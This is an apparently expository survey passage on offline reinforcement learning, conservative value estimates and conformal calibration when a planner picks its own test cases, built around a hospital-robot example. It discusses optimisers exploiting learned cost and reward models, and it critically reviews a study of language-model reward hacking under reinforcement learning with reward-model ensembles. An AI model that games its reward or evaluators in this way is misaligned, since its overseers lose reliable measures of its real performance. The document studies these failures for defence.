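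Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the training loss to counter this. Their formulas use rewards. With the signs reversed for costs, training minimises

α·(E_data[Q(s, a)] − E_μ[Q(s, a)]) + ½·E_data[(Q(s, a) − y)²].

Both averages in the first term run over recorded states. E_data uses the recorded actions, while E_μ uses actions from a distribution μ that favours whatever currently looks cheap. Each round of training therefore does three things:

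1. It pulls the estimates for recorded actions towards their targets.
2. It raises the estimated cost of actions drawn from μ.
3. It lowers the estimated cost of recorded actions.

In the main version, μ gives each action a weight proportional to exp(−Q(s, a)). The net upward push on an action's predicted cost is α times the difference between this weight and the action's share of the records. This raises the predicted cost of actions that have low predictions but rarely appear in the records, and lowers it for common actions with high predictions. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the squared error as an anchor for familiar actions, so that the penalty mostly affects unfamiliar ones.

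Suppose that at a junction, 90% of the robot's recorded trips took the corridor and 10% took a side passage. A new policy takes the side passage 60% of the time, μ equals that policy, and α is 1. If the records give the right average costs, the loss is smallest when each estimate equals the true cost plus α(μ/β − 1), where β is the action's share of the recorded trips. The side passage's estimate is then 0.6/0.1 − 1 = 5 too high, and the corridor's is about 0.56 too low. Averaged over the new policy's choices, the estimated cost is about 2.8 too high.

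*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this average overestimate is α times the chi-squared divergence between the policy and past behaviour. Huang and colleagues use the same divergence to keep a language model's answers near its base model. In conservative Q-learning, the divergence results from changing the scores.

### What the bound covers

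Kumar and colleagues prove that if μ matches the policy and α is large enough, then with high probability the policy's estimated average cost is at least its true average cost in every recorded state. α must outweigh the sampling error, so it can be smaller with more data. The bound doesn't apply to each action separately, as the corridor's estimate shows. Removing the term that lowers recorded actions' costs gives a bound for every action, but makes the estimates much more pessimistic.

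A planner picks the action with the lowest score, and a bound on an average over actions only weakly constrains that one score. When the policy follows the Q-function, the proof also requires the policy to change slowly between updates, but a planner can switch immediately to a new lowest-scoring action.

The guarantee also covers only states in the data. A wet floor is a state that none of the hospital robot's training trips included, so the penalty never directly adjusts the cost of any action on it. The proofs assume that the records contain every action at least occasionally in each recorded state. For an action with no records, μ/β is infinite, and in practice the action's predicted cost depends on how the network generalises. Kumar and colleagues extend their results to linear models and some simplified networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

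The experiments included a direct check of the bound on a simulated one-legged hopper. The table shows the predicted cost minus the actual cost, so a negative number means the policy looked better than it was. The last two columns show results using the highest cost estimate from an ensemble.

| Dataset | Conservative Q-learning | Without lowering recorded costs | Highest of 10 | Highest of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
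| Medium and expert | +43 | +151 | −320,000 | −24,000 |
| Mixed | +11 | +23 | −8,900 | −2,500 |
| Medium | +7 | +157 | −1.1 trillion | −885,000 |

Taking the worst case over an ensemble did not stop errors from feeding back through the training targets. Chang and colleagues had more success with a similar rule, but their system kept collecting new data, which could correct its estimates.

How well conservative Q-learning works also depends on what the records contain. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* mixed records of expert and random behaviour from two simulated robots and found that performance fell as the random share grew. This makes sense, since the third step lowers the cost of recorded actions whether or not they were sensible.

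### Conservative objective models

Conservative Q-learning compares actions within a recorded state, but a planner's cost model often has to score a complete plan, which is more like rating an engineering design. Engineers who want a better design without running new tests can train a network on measurements of old designs to predict quality, then search for the design with the best prediction. This search can exploit the network's errors on designs outside its training data, which the review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) calls "objective hacking".

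Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, make the search part of training. In terms of costs, the method works as follows:

1. Take a recorded plan x with known cost c.
2. Starting from x, take 50 gradient steps that lower the current model's score ĉ. Call the result x′.
3. Adjust the network to raise ĉ(x′), lower ĉ(x) and bring ĉ(x) closer to c.
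4. Repeat with other recorded plans, searching against the updated network each time.

The loss is

α·(E_data[ĉ(x)] − E_found[ĉ(x′)]) + ½·E_data[(ĉ(x) − c)²].

Its form is nearly the same as before, but an explicit search now finds the plans whose predicted costs should go up. Trabucco and colleagues raise α during training when the average predicted cost of the found plans is lower than that of the recorded ones by more than a limit τ. They used one τ for all continuous tasks and another for all discrete ones, after putting the measurements on a common scale.

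This method can correct some errors that ensemble disagreement misses. The hospital's four models all predict a cost of about 6 for the wet floor, compared with 10 for the corridor. If the inner search reaches the wet floor, training raises its predicted cost without needing a label or disagreement between the models. The wet floor's true cost is 40, but raising the prediction by slightly more than 4 would be enough to make the robot choose the corridor. However, if the network represents wet and dry floors identically, training can't raise the predicted cost of one without raising the other's. The loss also doesn't depend on whether x′ is really bad, so training would also raise the predicted cost of an unrecorded courtyard route whose true cost is 5.

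The theoretical guarantee again applies to an average. With a large enough α, and under assumptions about how smoothly the true and learned functions vary, the average score of the plans found by the inner search is at least their average true cost. The bound for the plan finally chosen has an extra offset that depends on that plan's distance from the plans found during training.

In the 2021 experiments, each method proposed 128 designs for each of seven tasks, including robot bodies, proteins and superconductors. When only the best of the 128 counted, conservative objective models had a normalised average score of 0.985, against 0.852 for the next method, which searched against the mean of an ensemble. The median design is a more relevant measure for a robot, because it can't try 128 plans and keep the best. On the median, the lead was much smaller, at 0.590 against 0.574 for a method that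 generates designs directly.

### Where the model has to be accurate

Newer work focuses more on correct rankings and less on cautious scores. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* that the search has to identify the better design, and that accurate predictions are only one way to do that. A model can misrank two plans whose true costs differ by γ only if it is off by at least γ/2 on one of them. Small average errors therefore guarantee good rankings when γ is large, but may guarantee nothing when the best plans are only slightly better than the rest.

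Their method trains on pairs of designs, usually one from a high-quality group and one from the rest, and penalises the model for ranking them wrongly. On five tasks from Design-Bench, a standard set of design problems, the method had an average rank of 1.6 among seven recent methods, and an earlier ranking method came second with 2.6. The theoretical case is weaker because it compares upper bounds on the errors of ranking and ordinary regression, and a looser bound doesn't prove a larger error.

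Training a model to rank plans doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar plans. Lyu and colleagues trained models on the worst 60% of points from a two-dimensional test function and measured how often the models ranked near-optimal points below worse ones. This error rate rose with distance from the training data for ordinary regression and both ranking methods. They conclude that in some settings no offline method can avoid overoptimism, but their bound can't establish this because it only limits how large the error may be.

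Impossibility theorems by Balkanski and Singer, which Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) review in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, provide stronger evidence. One concerns a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. A model can learn these functions accurately on average, and an algorithm with access to the true function can minimise it efficiently. But no algorithm that sees only a reasonable number of samples can guarantee a result much closer than 0.5 to the minimum, because the samples contain too little information about where the minimum lies.

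Qian and colleagues propose requiring instead that the model be accurate at every point the optimiser visits when it runs on that model. They prove that this is enough for several combinations of problem and optimiser. One is a greedy search that adds items one at a time, with diminishing returns. For ten items, their formula guarantees about 65% of the best possible value if all the visited scores are exact. The guarantee falls to 59% if the scores can be off by 1%, and to 30% if they can be off by 10%, because errors accumulate over the ten choices.

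The proposed requirement applies to one optimiser at a time. Qian and colleagues used it to motivate a new method but did not verify that the method satisfies it. The method links recorded designs into chains of nearby improvements and trains a generative model on them. It had the best average rank, 3.1, among 25 methods on the same five tasks. The next two methods had average ranks of 4.8 and 5.9, and conservative objective models ranked below them. Like the 2021 experiments, both newer comparisons count only the best of 128 proposals.

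### When the deployed search is different

Trabucco and colleagues use 50 gradient steps in both training and the final search, so that the optimiser stays where training has made the model conservative. They also tested longer searches. Designs found with an ordinary model improved at first but soon got worse, while those found with a conservative model stayed good for much longer. This is encouraging, but the test covered only more steps of the same kind of search.

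A planner can leave the tested region in other ways. The cross-entropy method samples many action sequences and may never pass near the points that gradient descent found in training. Larger steps can have the same effect. Even an unchanged search becomes stronger if the planner runs it from many starting points and keeps the lowest score. Suppose conservative training raises the average score to 11 in the earlier example of 1,000 equally good plans with a true cost of 10. The average bound holds, but the lowest score will be about 4.5, so the model still underestimates the chosen plan's cost by 5.5.

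Engineers could use the deployed planner as the inner optimiser, running it from many recorded situations during training. Every training update would then require some planning, and engineers would have reason to retrain the cost model whenever they adopted a faster computer or a new search method. A margin added at planning time is easier to change because engineers can raise λ along with the search budget, but the margin still fails when the uncertainty estimate doesn't capture the cost model's error.

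### Pessimism's Paradox

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha et al., 2026) reports that when a system continues to learn after deployment, conservative training can increase reward hacking, in which the system's learned reward improves but its real performance does not.

Sahoo and colleagues first trained a language model with 14 billion parameters on pairs of answers that another AI model had rated, using direct preference optimisation. This method needs no separate reward model, and a parameter β controls how closely the language model stays to its starting point. They tried three values of β, then trained each resulting model with reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, using an ensemble of three smaller reward models to supply the reward. They divided the learned reward and the actual accuracy by their starting values, then subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward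 ratio. Their measure of damage adds up this gap over time, counting only the periods when it is positive. The damage rose with β, from 31.1 at β = 0.31 to 43.0 at β = 1.00 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

Their explanation is that conservative training makes answers less varied, which pushes them away from the reward models' training data and makes the ensemble easier to exploit. Most of their measurements don't support this. The entropy of the model's word choices, a measure of their variety, was nearly the same at all three settings, and the most conservative model's answers were the closest to the reward models' data. The one measurement that fits is that the ensemble disagreed more at higher β. They also try to prove in an appendix that entropy falls as β rises, but their derivation shows the opposite.

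The main result is also fragile. It rests on three numbers rising steadily, which would happen one time in six if their order were random. The penalty used during the later reinforcement learning grew with β too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier training. The gap was negative most of the time and reached about −3 million in the least conservative run, which suggests that one of the starting values was close to zero. A damage measure that ignores negative gaps is hard to interpret here.

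At most, the experiment shows that a more conservative starting policy does not always lead to less reward hacking later. It is not evidence against conservative Q-learning or conservative objective models, because Sahoo and colleagues tested neither. They do raise a plausible concern that, in systems that use one learned standard offline and another online, caution about the first standard's errors may not protect against errors in the second.

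### Averaging over plausible models

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) presents a more substantial challenge to conservatism. Suppose J(π, m) is the expected total cost of policy π if world model m is correct. A conservative method chooses the policy that minimises max_m J(π, m), the worst-case cost over the plausible models. The Bayesian alternative minimises the average of J(π, m) over the models, weighted by how probable each model is given the data.

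The policy also has a memory, so it can learn which model fits while it acts. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines and 100 plays. In the recorded data, the first machine pays half the time, and there are no records for the second. A sufficiently pessimistic policy always plays the first machine and wins about 50 times. The Bayesian policy tries the second for a while, then settles on whichever seems better. Suppose it spent ten plays on the second machine and then chose correctly. It would win about 90 times if the second machine pays 90% of the time, and about 46 times, only four fewer than the pessimistic policy, if that machine pays 10% of the time.

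The full system, NEUBAY, trains 100 world models and uses one of them throughout each simulated run. Runs often last hundreds of steps, which reduces the influence of the especially error-prone estimate of long-run value. With γ = 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after five steps but only 0.13 after 200. The table compares NEUBAY with the best conservative method that also learns a world model. Higher scores are better.

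| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robotic hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Maze navigation | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the highest average score on seven of the 33 datasets, and the improvement was statistically significant on three of them. It was among the best methods on five of the 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour and five of the seven with medium-quality behaviour and moderate coverage, but on only three of the 15 with medium-quality behaviour and narrow coverage.

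Ni and colleagues also added uncertainty penalties to NEUBAY without changing the rest of the design. On D4RL locomotion, a small penalty barely changed the average score, while the largest penalty lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. The effect varied greatly between datasets, and on one hopping dataset a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

These results show that offline learning doesn't always need an explicit penalty or a worst-case assumption, but not that a system can ignore uncertainty. NEUBAY stops a simulated run when the world models disagree more than they do anywhere in the training data, so it still relies on ensemble disagreement and can miss errors the models share. Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which is common in this field but would be difficult on a hospital ward.

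The Bayesian approach also assumes that the system can safely learn by trying. A bad play on a slot machine wastes only that play, whereas the robot's first attempt to cross a wet floor could injure a patient. Designers could assign injuries a very large penalty, but it would affect the average only if some of the world models predicted the fall.

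## Calibration when the planner chooses the test cases

A pessimistic planner needs margins that cover its cost model's errors. But a margin that passed a check on recorded trips can fail on the plans the planner picks far more often than its stated rate.

### Calibration, coverage and ranking

Suppose the hospital's engineers give every plan an upper bound on its cost and claim that the bounds hold 95% of the time. The coverage of the bounds is the fraction of plans whose true cost is at or below their own bound. The bounds are calibrated if their coverage is 95%.

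An uncertainty estimate can rank plans correctly without being calibrated. If the engineers divided every standard deviation by three, the kitchen would still rank as more uncertain than the corridor, but 95% bounds that assume Gaussian errors would hold only about 71% of the time. Bounds can also be calibrated without ranking anything, for example if the engineers add the same margin to every plan's predicted cost, just large enough to cover the actual cost of 95% of recorded trips.

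*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) defines coverage as an average over random draws of both the training data and the test case, so it guarantees nothing about any particular input. If 95% of trips use the corridor and 5% use the kitchen, a bound that always holds in the corridor and never in the kitchen has 95% coverage.

### Conformal prediction

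Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into bounds with guaranteed coverage, without assuming that the errors are Gaussian. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, uses n recorded trips that played no part in training. To get a 95% upper bound on cost, the engineers do the following:

1. For each of these calibration trips, they subtract the model's score from the true cost.
2. They sort the n differences from smallest to largest.
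3. They multiply n + 1 by 0.95, round up, and take the difference at that place in the list. With 99 trips, this is the 95th smallest. Call it q.
4. For a new plan with score ĉ, the upper bound is ĉ + q.

The method assumes that the calibration trips and the new plan are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. With 99 calibration trips, the new plan's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so with probability 95% it is among the 95 smallest and therefore at most q. With fewer than 19 trips, the position given by step 3 is past the end of the list, so the bound is infinite.

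The guarantee holds for any measure of error. If the engineers divide each difference by the ensemble's standard deviation for that trip, q is the number of standard deviations needed to cover 95% of recorded trips, and it can be used as λ in the pessimistic score. A better uncertainty measure usually gives tighter bounds, but average coverage is guaranteed even with a poor one.

A plan that a planner has picked for its low score is not exchangeable with ordinary recorded trips.

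### Coverage of the lowest-scored plan

Suppose 100 plans have the same true cost, and the model's errors on them are independent and Gaussian with the same standard deviation. Adding 1.645 standard deviations to each predicted cost gives an upper bound that holds 95% of the time. The planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Because the true costs are equal, this is the plan the model underestimates most, an instance of the optimizer's curse. Its bound holds only if all 100 bounds hold, which has a probability of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

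To correct for 100 comparisons, the engineers can let each bound fail only 0.05/100 of the time, which widens the margin to 3.29 standard deviations. If they don't want to assume Gaussian errors, they can apply the same correction to a conformal bound, but they need enough calibration trips to estimate a much rarer error. The last column gives the smallest number of trips for which the corrected bound is finite.

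| Plans compared | Chance that the uncorrected bound holds for the chosen plan | Corrected Gaussian margin (standard deviations) | Calibration trips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.645 | 19 |
| 10 | 60% | 2.58 | 199 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3.29 | 1,999 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 4.42 | 199,999 |

Like the optimizer's curse, the failure is milder when true costs differ widely. If the true costs of the 100 plans vary as much as the errors do, the uncorrected bound holds for the chosen plan about 44% of the time. If they vary five times as much as the errors, it holds about 88% of the time.

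No simple count of comparisons applies to a planner that follows gradients. Fifty gradient steps score only 50 plans, but each step takes the steepest of all possible directions, so a correction for 50 comparisons is too small. The cross-entropy method has a similar problem because each batch of plans depends on earlier scores. The engineers could instead correct for every plan that the search might reach. But a plan with 100 control values, each with ten settings, has 10^100 variants, and the earlier formula for pessimistic margins would give a margin of about 21.6 standard deviations. No feasible test could confirm that the errors follow the assumed distribution that far out.

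### Calibrating on the planner's own choices

The engineers can avoid counting comparisons if they calibrate on plans the planner has chosen. They run the planner in many situations, carry out each chosen plan and apply the four steps above to the results. Each calibration error then includes the bias from the search, so q grows to cover it. Nineteen such plans are enough for a finite bound, however many candidates the planner scored.

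Calibrating on the planner's own choices works only if its later choices are exchangeable with the ones used for calibration. The kinds of situation, the cost model, the search method and the search budget must all stay the same. Even a faster computer could void the guarantee if it lets the planner consider more plans. Someone also has to carry out the chosen plans to measure their actual costs, and on the ward those plans might include the trip over the wet floor. A simulator removes the danger, but the bound then covers only the simulated cost.

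Selection can also happen again after the planner chooses a plan, for example if the robot acts only when the plan's upper bound is below some limit. The 5% failure rate is an average over all the planner's choices, and the failures may be concentrated among the plans that pass this check. If half of them pass, the bounds could fail for up to 10% of the plans the robot carries out.

### Reweighting for the planner's choices

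Fannjiang and colleagues studied the same problem in protein design, where an engineer trains a model on measured proteins and uses it to propose better ones. They call this "feedback covariate shift," in which the test inputs depend on the training data but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

The method weights each recorded case by its probability under the design procedure divided by its probability under the process that produced the records. For the robot, a recorded trip would count for more if the planner were likely to propose it. The bound then comes from a weighted percentile of the errors. The new plan also has a weight in this percentile, and the split version treats its unknown error as infinite.

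Suppose there are 999 calibration trips with an average weight of 1, and the planner is 20 times as likely to propose the new plan as the recording process was. The new plan then has about 2% of the total weight, and the bound uses roughly the 97th percentile of the weighted calibration errors instead of the 95th. If the planner is 100 times as likely to propose it, the new plan has 9% of the weight. This exceeds the 5% allowed for failures, so the bound is infinite. An infinite bound doesn't help choose a route, but it correctly indicates that the records can't support a 95% claim about this plan.

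The full version of the method doesn't need separate calibration data. It tries many candidate values for the new case's outcome. For each value, it leaves out every recorded case in turn, retrains the model and works out which inputs the design procedure would then favour. With n records and 100 candidate values, this takes 100(n + 1) training runs if done directly, although Fannjiang and colleagues show that n + 1 are enough for some simple models. For a large neural network, splitting the data into training and calibration sets is more practical.

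Both versions need the probability with which the planner proposes each plan, and every plan it might propose must have had some chance of appearing in the records. Fannjiang and colleagues meet the first condition by sampling designs at random, giving those with better predictions a higher probability. A planner that always returns the lowest-scoring plan doesn't spread probability across plans in this way. For designers who use gradients or local changes, Fannjiang and colleagues suggest running the design procedure many times to estimate the distribution of its outputs, but this would be hard for plans with 100 control values. The kitchen route violates the second condition because the hospital never sent its robot there.

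*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the weighting to agents that choose repeatedly, where each new input can depend on all earlier data. This setting is closer to that of a robot that keeps learning on the ward. The relation between inputs and outcomes must still be fixed.

### When the bounds choose the policy

Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using their bounds to decide how hard to optimise. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues point out in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) that this use voids the guarantee. The bounds are valid for any fixed policy, but engineers who compare several policies and deploy the most ambitious one that looks safe tend to pick one whose risk the calibration data understate.

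Their remedy makes the choice of policy part of the calibration. It requires a safe policy π₀ whose average loss is already at most α, where the loss might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. It then works as follows:

1. Take a new policy π that someone has optimised for performance, and define a capped version that chooses action a with probability proportional to the smaller of π(a) and β·π₀(a).
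2. Start with a small β, which keeps the capped policy close to the safe one.
3. Reweight the safe policy's recorded losses to estimate the capped policy's average loss, and count the unseen next case as the worst possible loss, B.
4. Raise β step by step until the estimate exceeds α, then keep the last value that passed.

The deployed policy's average loss is at most α + max(α, B − α)·ε, where ε limits the relative change in the chosen β when one calibration record replaces another. With a collision limit of 5% and an ε of 0.1, the guarantee is 14.5%. An unstable choice of β can therefore make the guarantee much weaker than the limit the engineers asked for. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which require summing over all possible orderings of the data, but Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice.

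One test used a small language model to propose sequences for an artificial problem modeled on the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of the proposals soon broke the problem's constraints. The method kept violations under control, and with limits above 60% it also slightly improved the best results, probably because the model wasted fewer trials on invalid sequences. In another experiment, a model chose its own training examples from three datasets, and the method held violations to a limit of 20%, though a hospital would need a far lower limit.

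Because the losses come from recorded outcomes, a shared error in the robot's cost models can't distort the estimate. But the guarantee covers average loss over many uses and doesn't bound the cost of any one plan. Prinster and colleagues note that it is less informative about whether a given action is safe in a given context.

### Conformal bounds inside a planner

In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) build weighted conformal bounds into a planner called CP-SLS-MPC. One network predicts the next state, and a second estimates the size and shape of the first's errors. For each step of a plan, the method scales the second network's estimate so that it covers enough of the errors in a calibration set. Calibration points count for less the further they are from the planned state and action. The result is an ellipsoid that should contain the next state.

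The planner combines these ellipsoids into a tube around the predicted path and requires the whole tube to avoid obstacles. It plans 15 steps ahead and allows each step's bound to fail with probability 0.1/15, so the chance that any bound fails along the plan is at most 10% plus a term for distribution shift.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested it in simulation against a planner that ignored model error and one that used a conformal bound of the same size everywhere. In two of the tests, the vehicle had to cross or pass near a region that was missing from the training data and had different true dynamics. The table gives successful runs out of ten and, in brackets, the average computing time per step.

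| Task | No bound | Same bound everywhere | CP-SLS-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, familiar region | 10 (53 ms) | 10 (127 ms) | 10 (127 ms) |
| Car, unfamiliar region | 8 (54 ms) | 9 (131 ms) | 10 (130 ms) |
| Quadcopter, unfamiliar region | 4 (63 ms) | not reported | 8 (222 ms) |

One of the two quadcopter failures was numerical and did not cause a collision. The results are encouraging, but each planner had only ten runs. If the two planners were equally good, a gap as large as 8 against 4 in either direction would still arise by chance about 17% of the time.

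The guarantee relies heavily on the assumption that model errors change gradually from place to place. In another car test, the errors fell outside the ellipsoids when the car first entered unfamiliar territory. They came back inside as the planner added new observations to the calibration set, and did so sooner when the initial set was smaller.

The weights partly explain the delay. With the car's settings and 10,000 calibration points, the bound becomes infinite only when all the points are about 138 units from the planned state and action. Distance here combines position, heading, speed and controls, and no two points in the sampled region are more than 37 units apart. Distance from the data alone therefore widens the bound very little, so either the error network has to detect unfamiliar states and actions or the planner has to learn about them from new observations.

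The proof also assumes that the calibration data are independent of the states and controls that occur. But the planner uses bounds computed from those data to choose a path, and it tends to select paths with small tubes. It can therefore favour places where the calibration errors happen to be too small. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that adding observations during the run may break independence, but they expect this to matter little when the calibration set is large.

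The guarantee for a whole run weakens as well, since each new plan adds another chance of failure. If that chance is 1/150 per plan, the guarantee reaches zero after 150 plans even without distribution shift, which is 7.5 seconds at the time step used in the quadcopter data.

CP-SLS-MPC bounds the error of one-step predictions of the dynamics. Known formulas describe the obstacles, so a tube that always contains the true trajectory is enough to avoid them. With a learned guardrail cost, the designers would need a second bound for the cost model's errors.

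Wendl and colleagues bound the total cost of a policy, but under a stronger assumption. With high probability, their model's error bounds must hold for every state and action at once, so they hold whichever plan is chosen. They derive such bounds for smooth dynamics of known complexity with Gaussian noise, but their experiments use neural networks, for which their theory doesn't show that the bounds hold. The cost function is again known, and the cost bound accounts only for uncertainty in the dynamics.

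### Conformal scaling in offline reinforcement learning

Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, uses a conformal calculation to adjust how conservative a system is in different states. UNIQ builds on implicit Q-learning, which estimates the value of a state only from recorded actions. A setting τ controls how far the estimate leans towards the best of those actions, and the original method uses one τ everywhere. UNIQ instead does the following:

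1. It trains several value networks and measures their disagreement σ(s) in each state.
2. On 20% of the data, held out from training, it computes |r + γV(s′) − V(s)|, the mismatch between a state's value and the reward r plus the discounted value of the next state.
3. It takes a high percentile q̂ of these mismatches and divides σ(s) by it.
4. It lowers τ where the ratio is high. It also subtracts κσ from the values used as training targets, where κ is a fixed weight for each task.

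If the value networks are fixed, the percentile has a coverage guarantee for the mismatch on new data like the records. But UNIQ uses the percentile to scale the disagreement, which is a different quantity, so Upadhyay calls q̂ a scale factor and not a guarantee for each state. The mismatch also doesn't measure the error in the value estimate. With γ = 0.99, if V(s′) is too high by 10 and V(s) by 9.9, the errors cancel and the mismatch doesn't change. UNIQ therefore doesn't bound the true cost of a plan or the error in a value estimate.

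UNIQ may still be a useful heuristic. On nine simulated locomotion datasets, it had an average score of 85.2, compared with 81.6 for implicit Q-learning and 92.9 for EDAC, which uses a much larger ensemble. UNIQ needed about 250 megabytes of graphics memory, a tenth of the estimate for EDAC.

The evidence that the conformal step caused the improvement is weaker. In tests on four datasets, removing it lowered the average score from 59.4 to 45.2, but about three quarters of that drop came from one hopping dataset, where the score fell from 59.3 to 16.1. These tests used a single random seed. In the main results, which average three seeds, the full method scored 101.6 on the same dataset rather than 59.3. A caption suggests that the main results use each run's best score, which may explain the difference and would also favour UNIQ over the published baselines.

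Upadhyay also used the calibration data to choose κ for each dataset, so the system computed its final percentile from data that had already been used for tuning. The trained policy can also visit states that are rare in the records. Upadhyay mentions reweighting as a possible extension.

### A certificate for ensembles

Afrin and Shihab's bound on how much a search can overstate quality requires the variance of the ensemble's error, which is unknown. They propose a certificate that estimates this variance from outside evidence. For each of m test prompts, engineers draw two answers and compare the ensemble's scores with two separate quality measures whose errors are unrelated. Taking the difference between the two answers' scores removes any error common to the whole prompt, and using two measures stops noise in either one from inflating the estimate. The certificate then adds a correction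 for the limited sample and uses the resulting variance in the bound.

Afrin and Shihab tried this on school mathematics problems with 80 pairs of answers. The median variance estimate was only 0.017, but the correction was about 0.61. In all 855 combinations of ensemble, scoring rule and search budget, the certificate allowed the largest error possible on the scale, so it was valid but gave no information. They calculate that about 100,000 pairs would reduce the correction to the size of the variance.

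Even that many pairs might not be enough. An error with a variance of 0.017 could still reach its maximum of 2 on about one answer in 236. A search over 32 answers would then include such an answer about 13% of the time, so no bound with 97.5% confidence could rule out the maximum error. The engineers would also need evidence about how often very large errors occur.

The certificate further assumes that every searched candidate comes from the same distribution as the test pairs. If the search is adaptive, calibration must also hold given the search history, as in Afrin and Shihab's original bound. They warn that repeatedly training a policy against the same evaluators can move the policy to regions where calibration fails.

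### Searching for low cost and low uncertainty together

A pessimistic planner minimises ĉ + λu, so it selects for plans with underestimated uncertainty u as well as plans with underestimated cost ĉ.

This can happen without any systematic fault in the ensemble. Suppose 1,000 unfamiliar plans all truly cost 10, and four models score each plan with independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation 6. For about 1.6% of the plans, or 16 of them, the four scores will agree by luck closely enough that their standard deviation is below 1.2. The lowest mean score among those 16 will average about 4.7. With λ = 2, the planner will therefore typically find a plan with a pessimistic score of about 7 or less, well below its true cost. More models would make such coincidences rarer but would not help with shared errors like the one about the wet floor.

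If the cost model and the uncertainty estimate are both differentiable, an optimiser can use their gradients to change a plan so that predicted cost and estimated uncertainty both fall, rather than finding such plans by chance. A learned uncertainty estimate may be especially easy to exploit, because it is itself a network with gaps in its training. Distance to the recorded data is harder to exploit if it is computed from measured quantities such as position, but a distance computed from a network's internal features depends on what that network can distinguish.

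In some experiments that let a search reduce an uncertainty measure, lower measured uncertainty went with better real behaviour. In the driving study by Henaff and colleagues, a policy trained to lower both predicted cost and uncertainty succeeded far more often than one trained on cost alone. In one car test, Srinivasan and colleagues added a penalty for distance from the calibration points. The car mostly took a longer route around the unfamiliar region, and the average prediction error fell from 0.028 to 0.003.

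But the optimiser in those experiments was optimising for task performance. Neither study deliberately searched for bad plans with low predicted cost and low reported uncertainty. A direct test for a planner with a learned cost would give an attacker the true cost from a simulator and the gradients of both estimates, then measure how often it finds such plans as its search budget grows. If it finds them easily, a stronger planner might also reach them just by minimising the pessimistic score.

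## Whether avoiding unfamiliar plans avoids harm

The hospital robot can hit a patient even if its planner's uncertainty estimates are perfectly calibrated, because a plan with low uncertainty can still be dangerous. Pessimism works best when the uncertain plans are the dangerous ones, but the robot can also encounter uncertain plans that are safe and low-uncertainty plans that are dangerous.

| | Safe | Dangerous |
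|---|---|---|
| Familiar | The usual corridor | The laundry doors, where staff recorded many collisions |
| Unfamiliar | A newly opened covered walkway | The kitchen |

A penalty for unfamiliarity gives the right result for the corridor and the kitchen, but it makes the robot avoid the walkway unnecessarily. At the laundry doors the penalty is close to zero because there is plenty of data, so the robot avoids them only if its cost model has learned from the collisions.

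The wet floor belongs with the kitchen, although a penalty based on ensemble disagreement treats it as familiar.

### Inverse reward design

The strongest argument for avoiding the unfamiliar is that it can protect against hazards the designer forgot. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated robot that crosses a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target. Its designer writes a reward function that works well on a training map of 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map also contains 5% lava, which the designer never considered. A robot that follows this function literally may drive straight through the lava.

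Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the written function as evidence about what the designer wanted:

1. They assume that the designer chose a function that produces good behaviour on the training map. If the true reward has weights w, the probability of writing a particular function is proportional to exp(β·w·φ). Here φ lists how much of each terrain the robot crosses, on average, when it follows that function on the training map, and β measures the designer's skill.
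2. They apply Bayes' rule to get a probability distribution over the true weights. The exact calculation would require a comparison with every function the designer could have written, so they approximate it.
3. They draw a sample of reward functions from this distribution.
4. The robot takes the route that does best under the worst function in the sample.

No route on the training map crosses lava, so the weight on lava is always multiplied by zero. Every lava weight therefore fits the designer's choice equally well, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, though it becomes more certain about dirt and grass.

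Suppose the cost of a lava cell could be anything from −5 to 5, with an average of 0, and a shortcut crosses three such cells. A planner that minimises average cost takes the shortcut. In the worst case the lava adds 15, so a planner that minimises worst-case cost takes any detour that adds less than 15. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this risk-averse planning, although the uncertainty is about the cost function rather than chance outcomes.

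In the easier experiments, the robot had an indicator for each terrain, including lava. In the harder ones, it had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain. One version of the designer's function was a linear regression fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells, so it was a learned reward model with no lava in its training data. The robot still entered lava much less often than one that followed the function literally. Both robots did worse when the function used the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

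The method succeeds partly because lava is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold" if it had never seen one. Success also requires features that distinguish lava from dirt, and a set of candidate reward functions that includes one close to the true reward. If the robot described terrain by its colour values, for example, a weighted sum of those values might not be able to represent the true reward.

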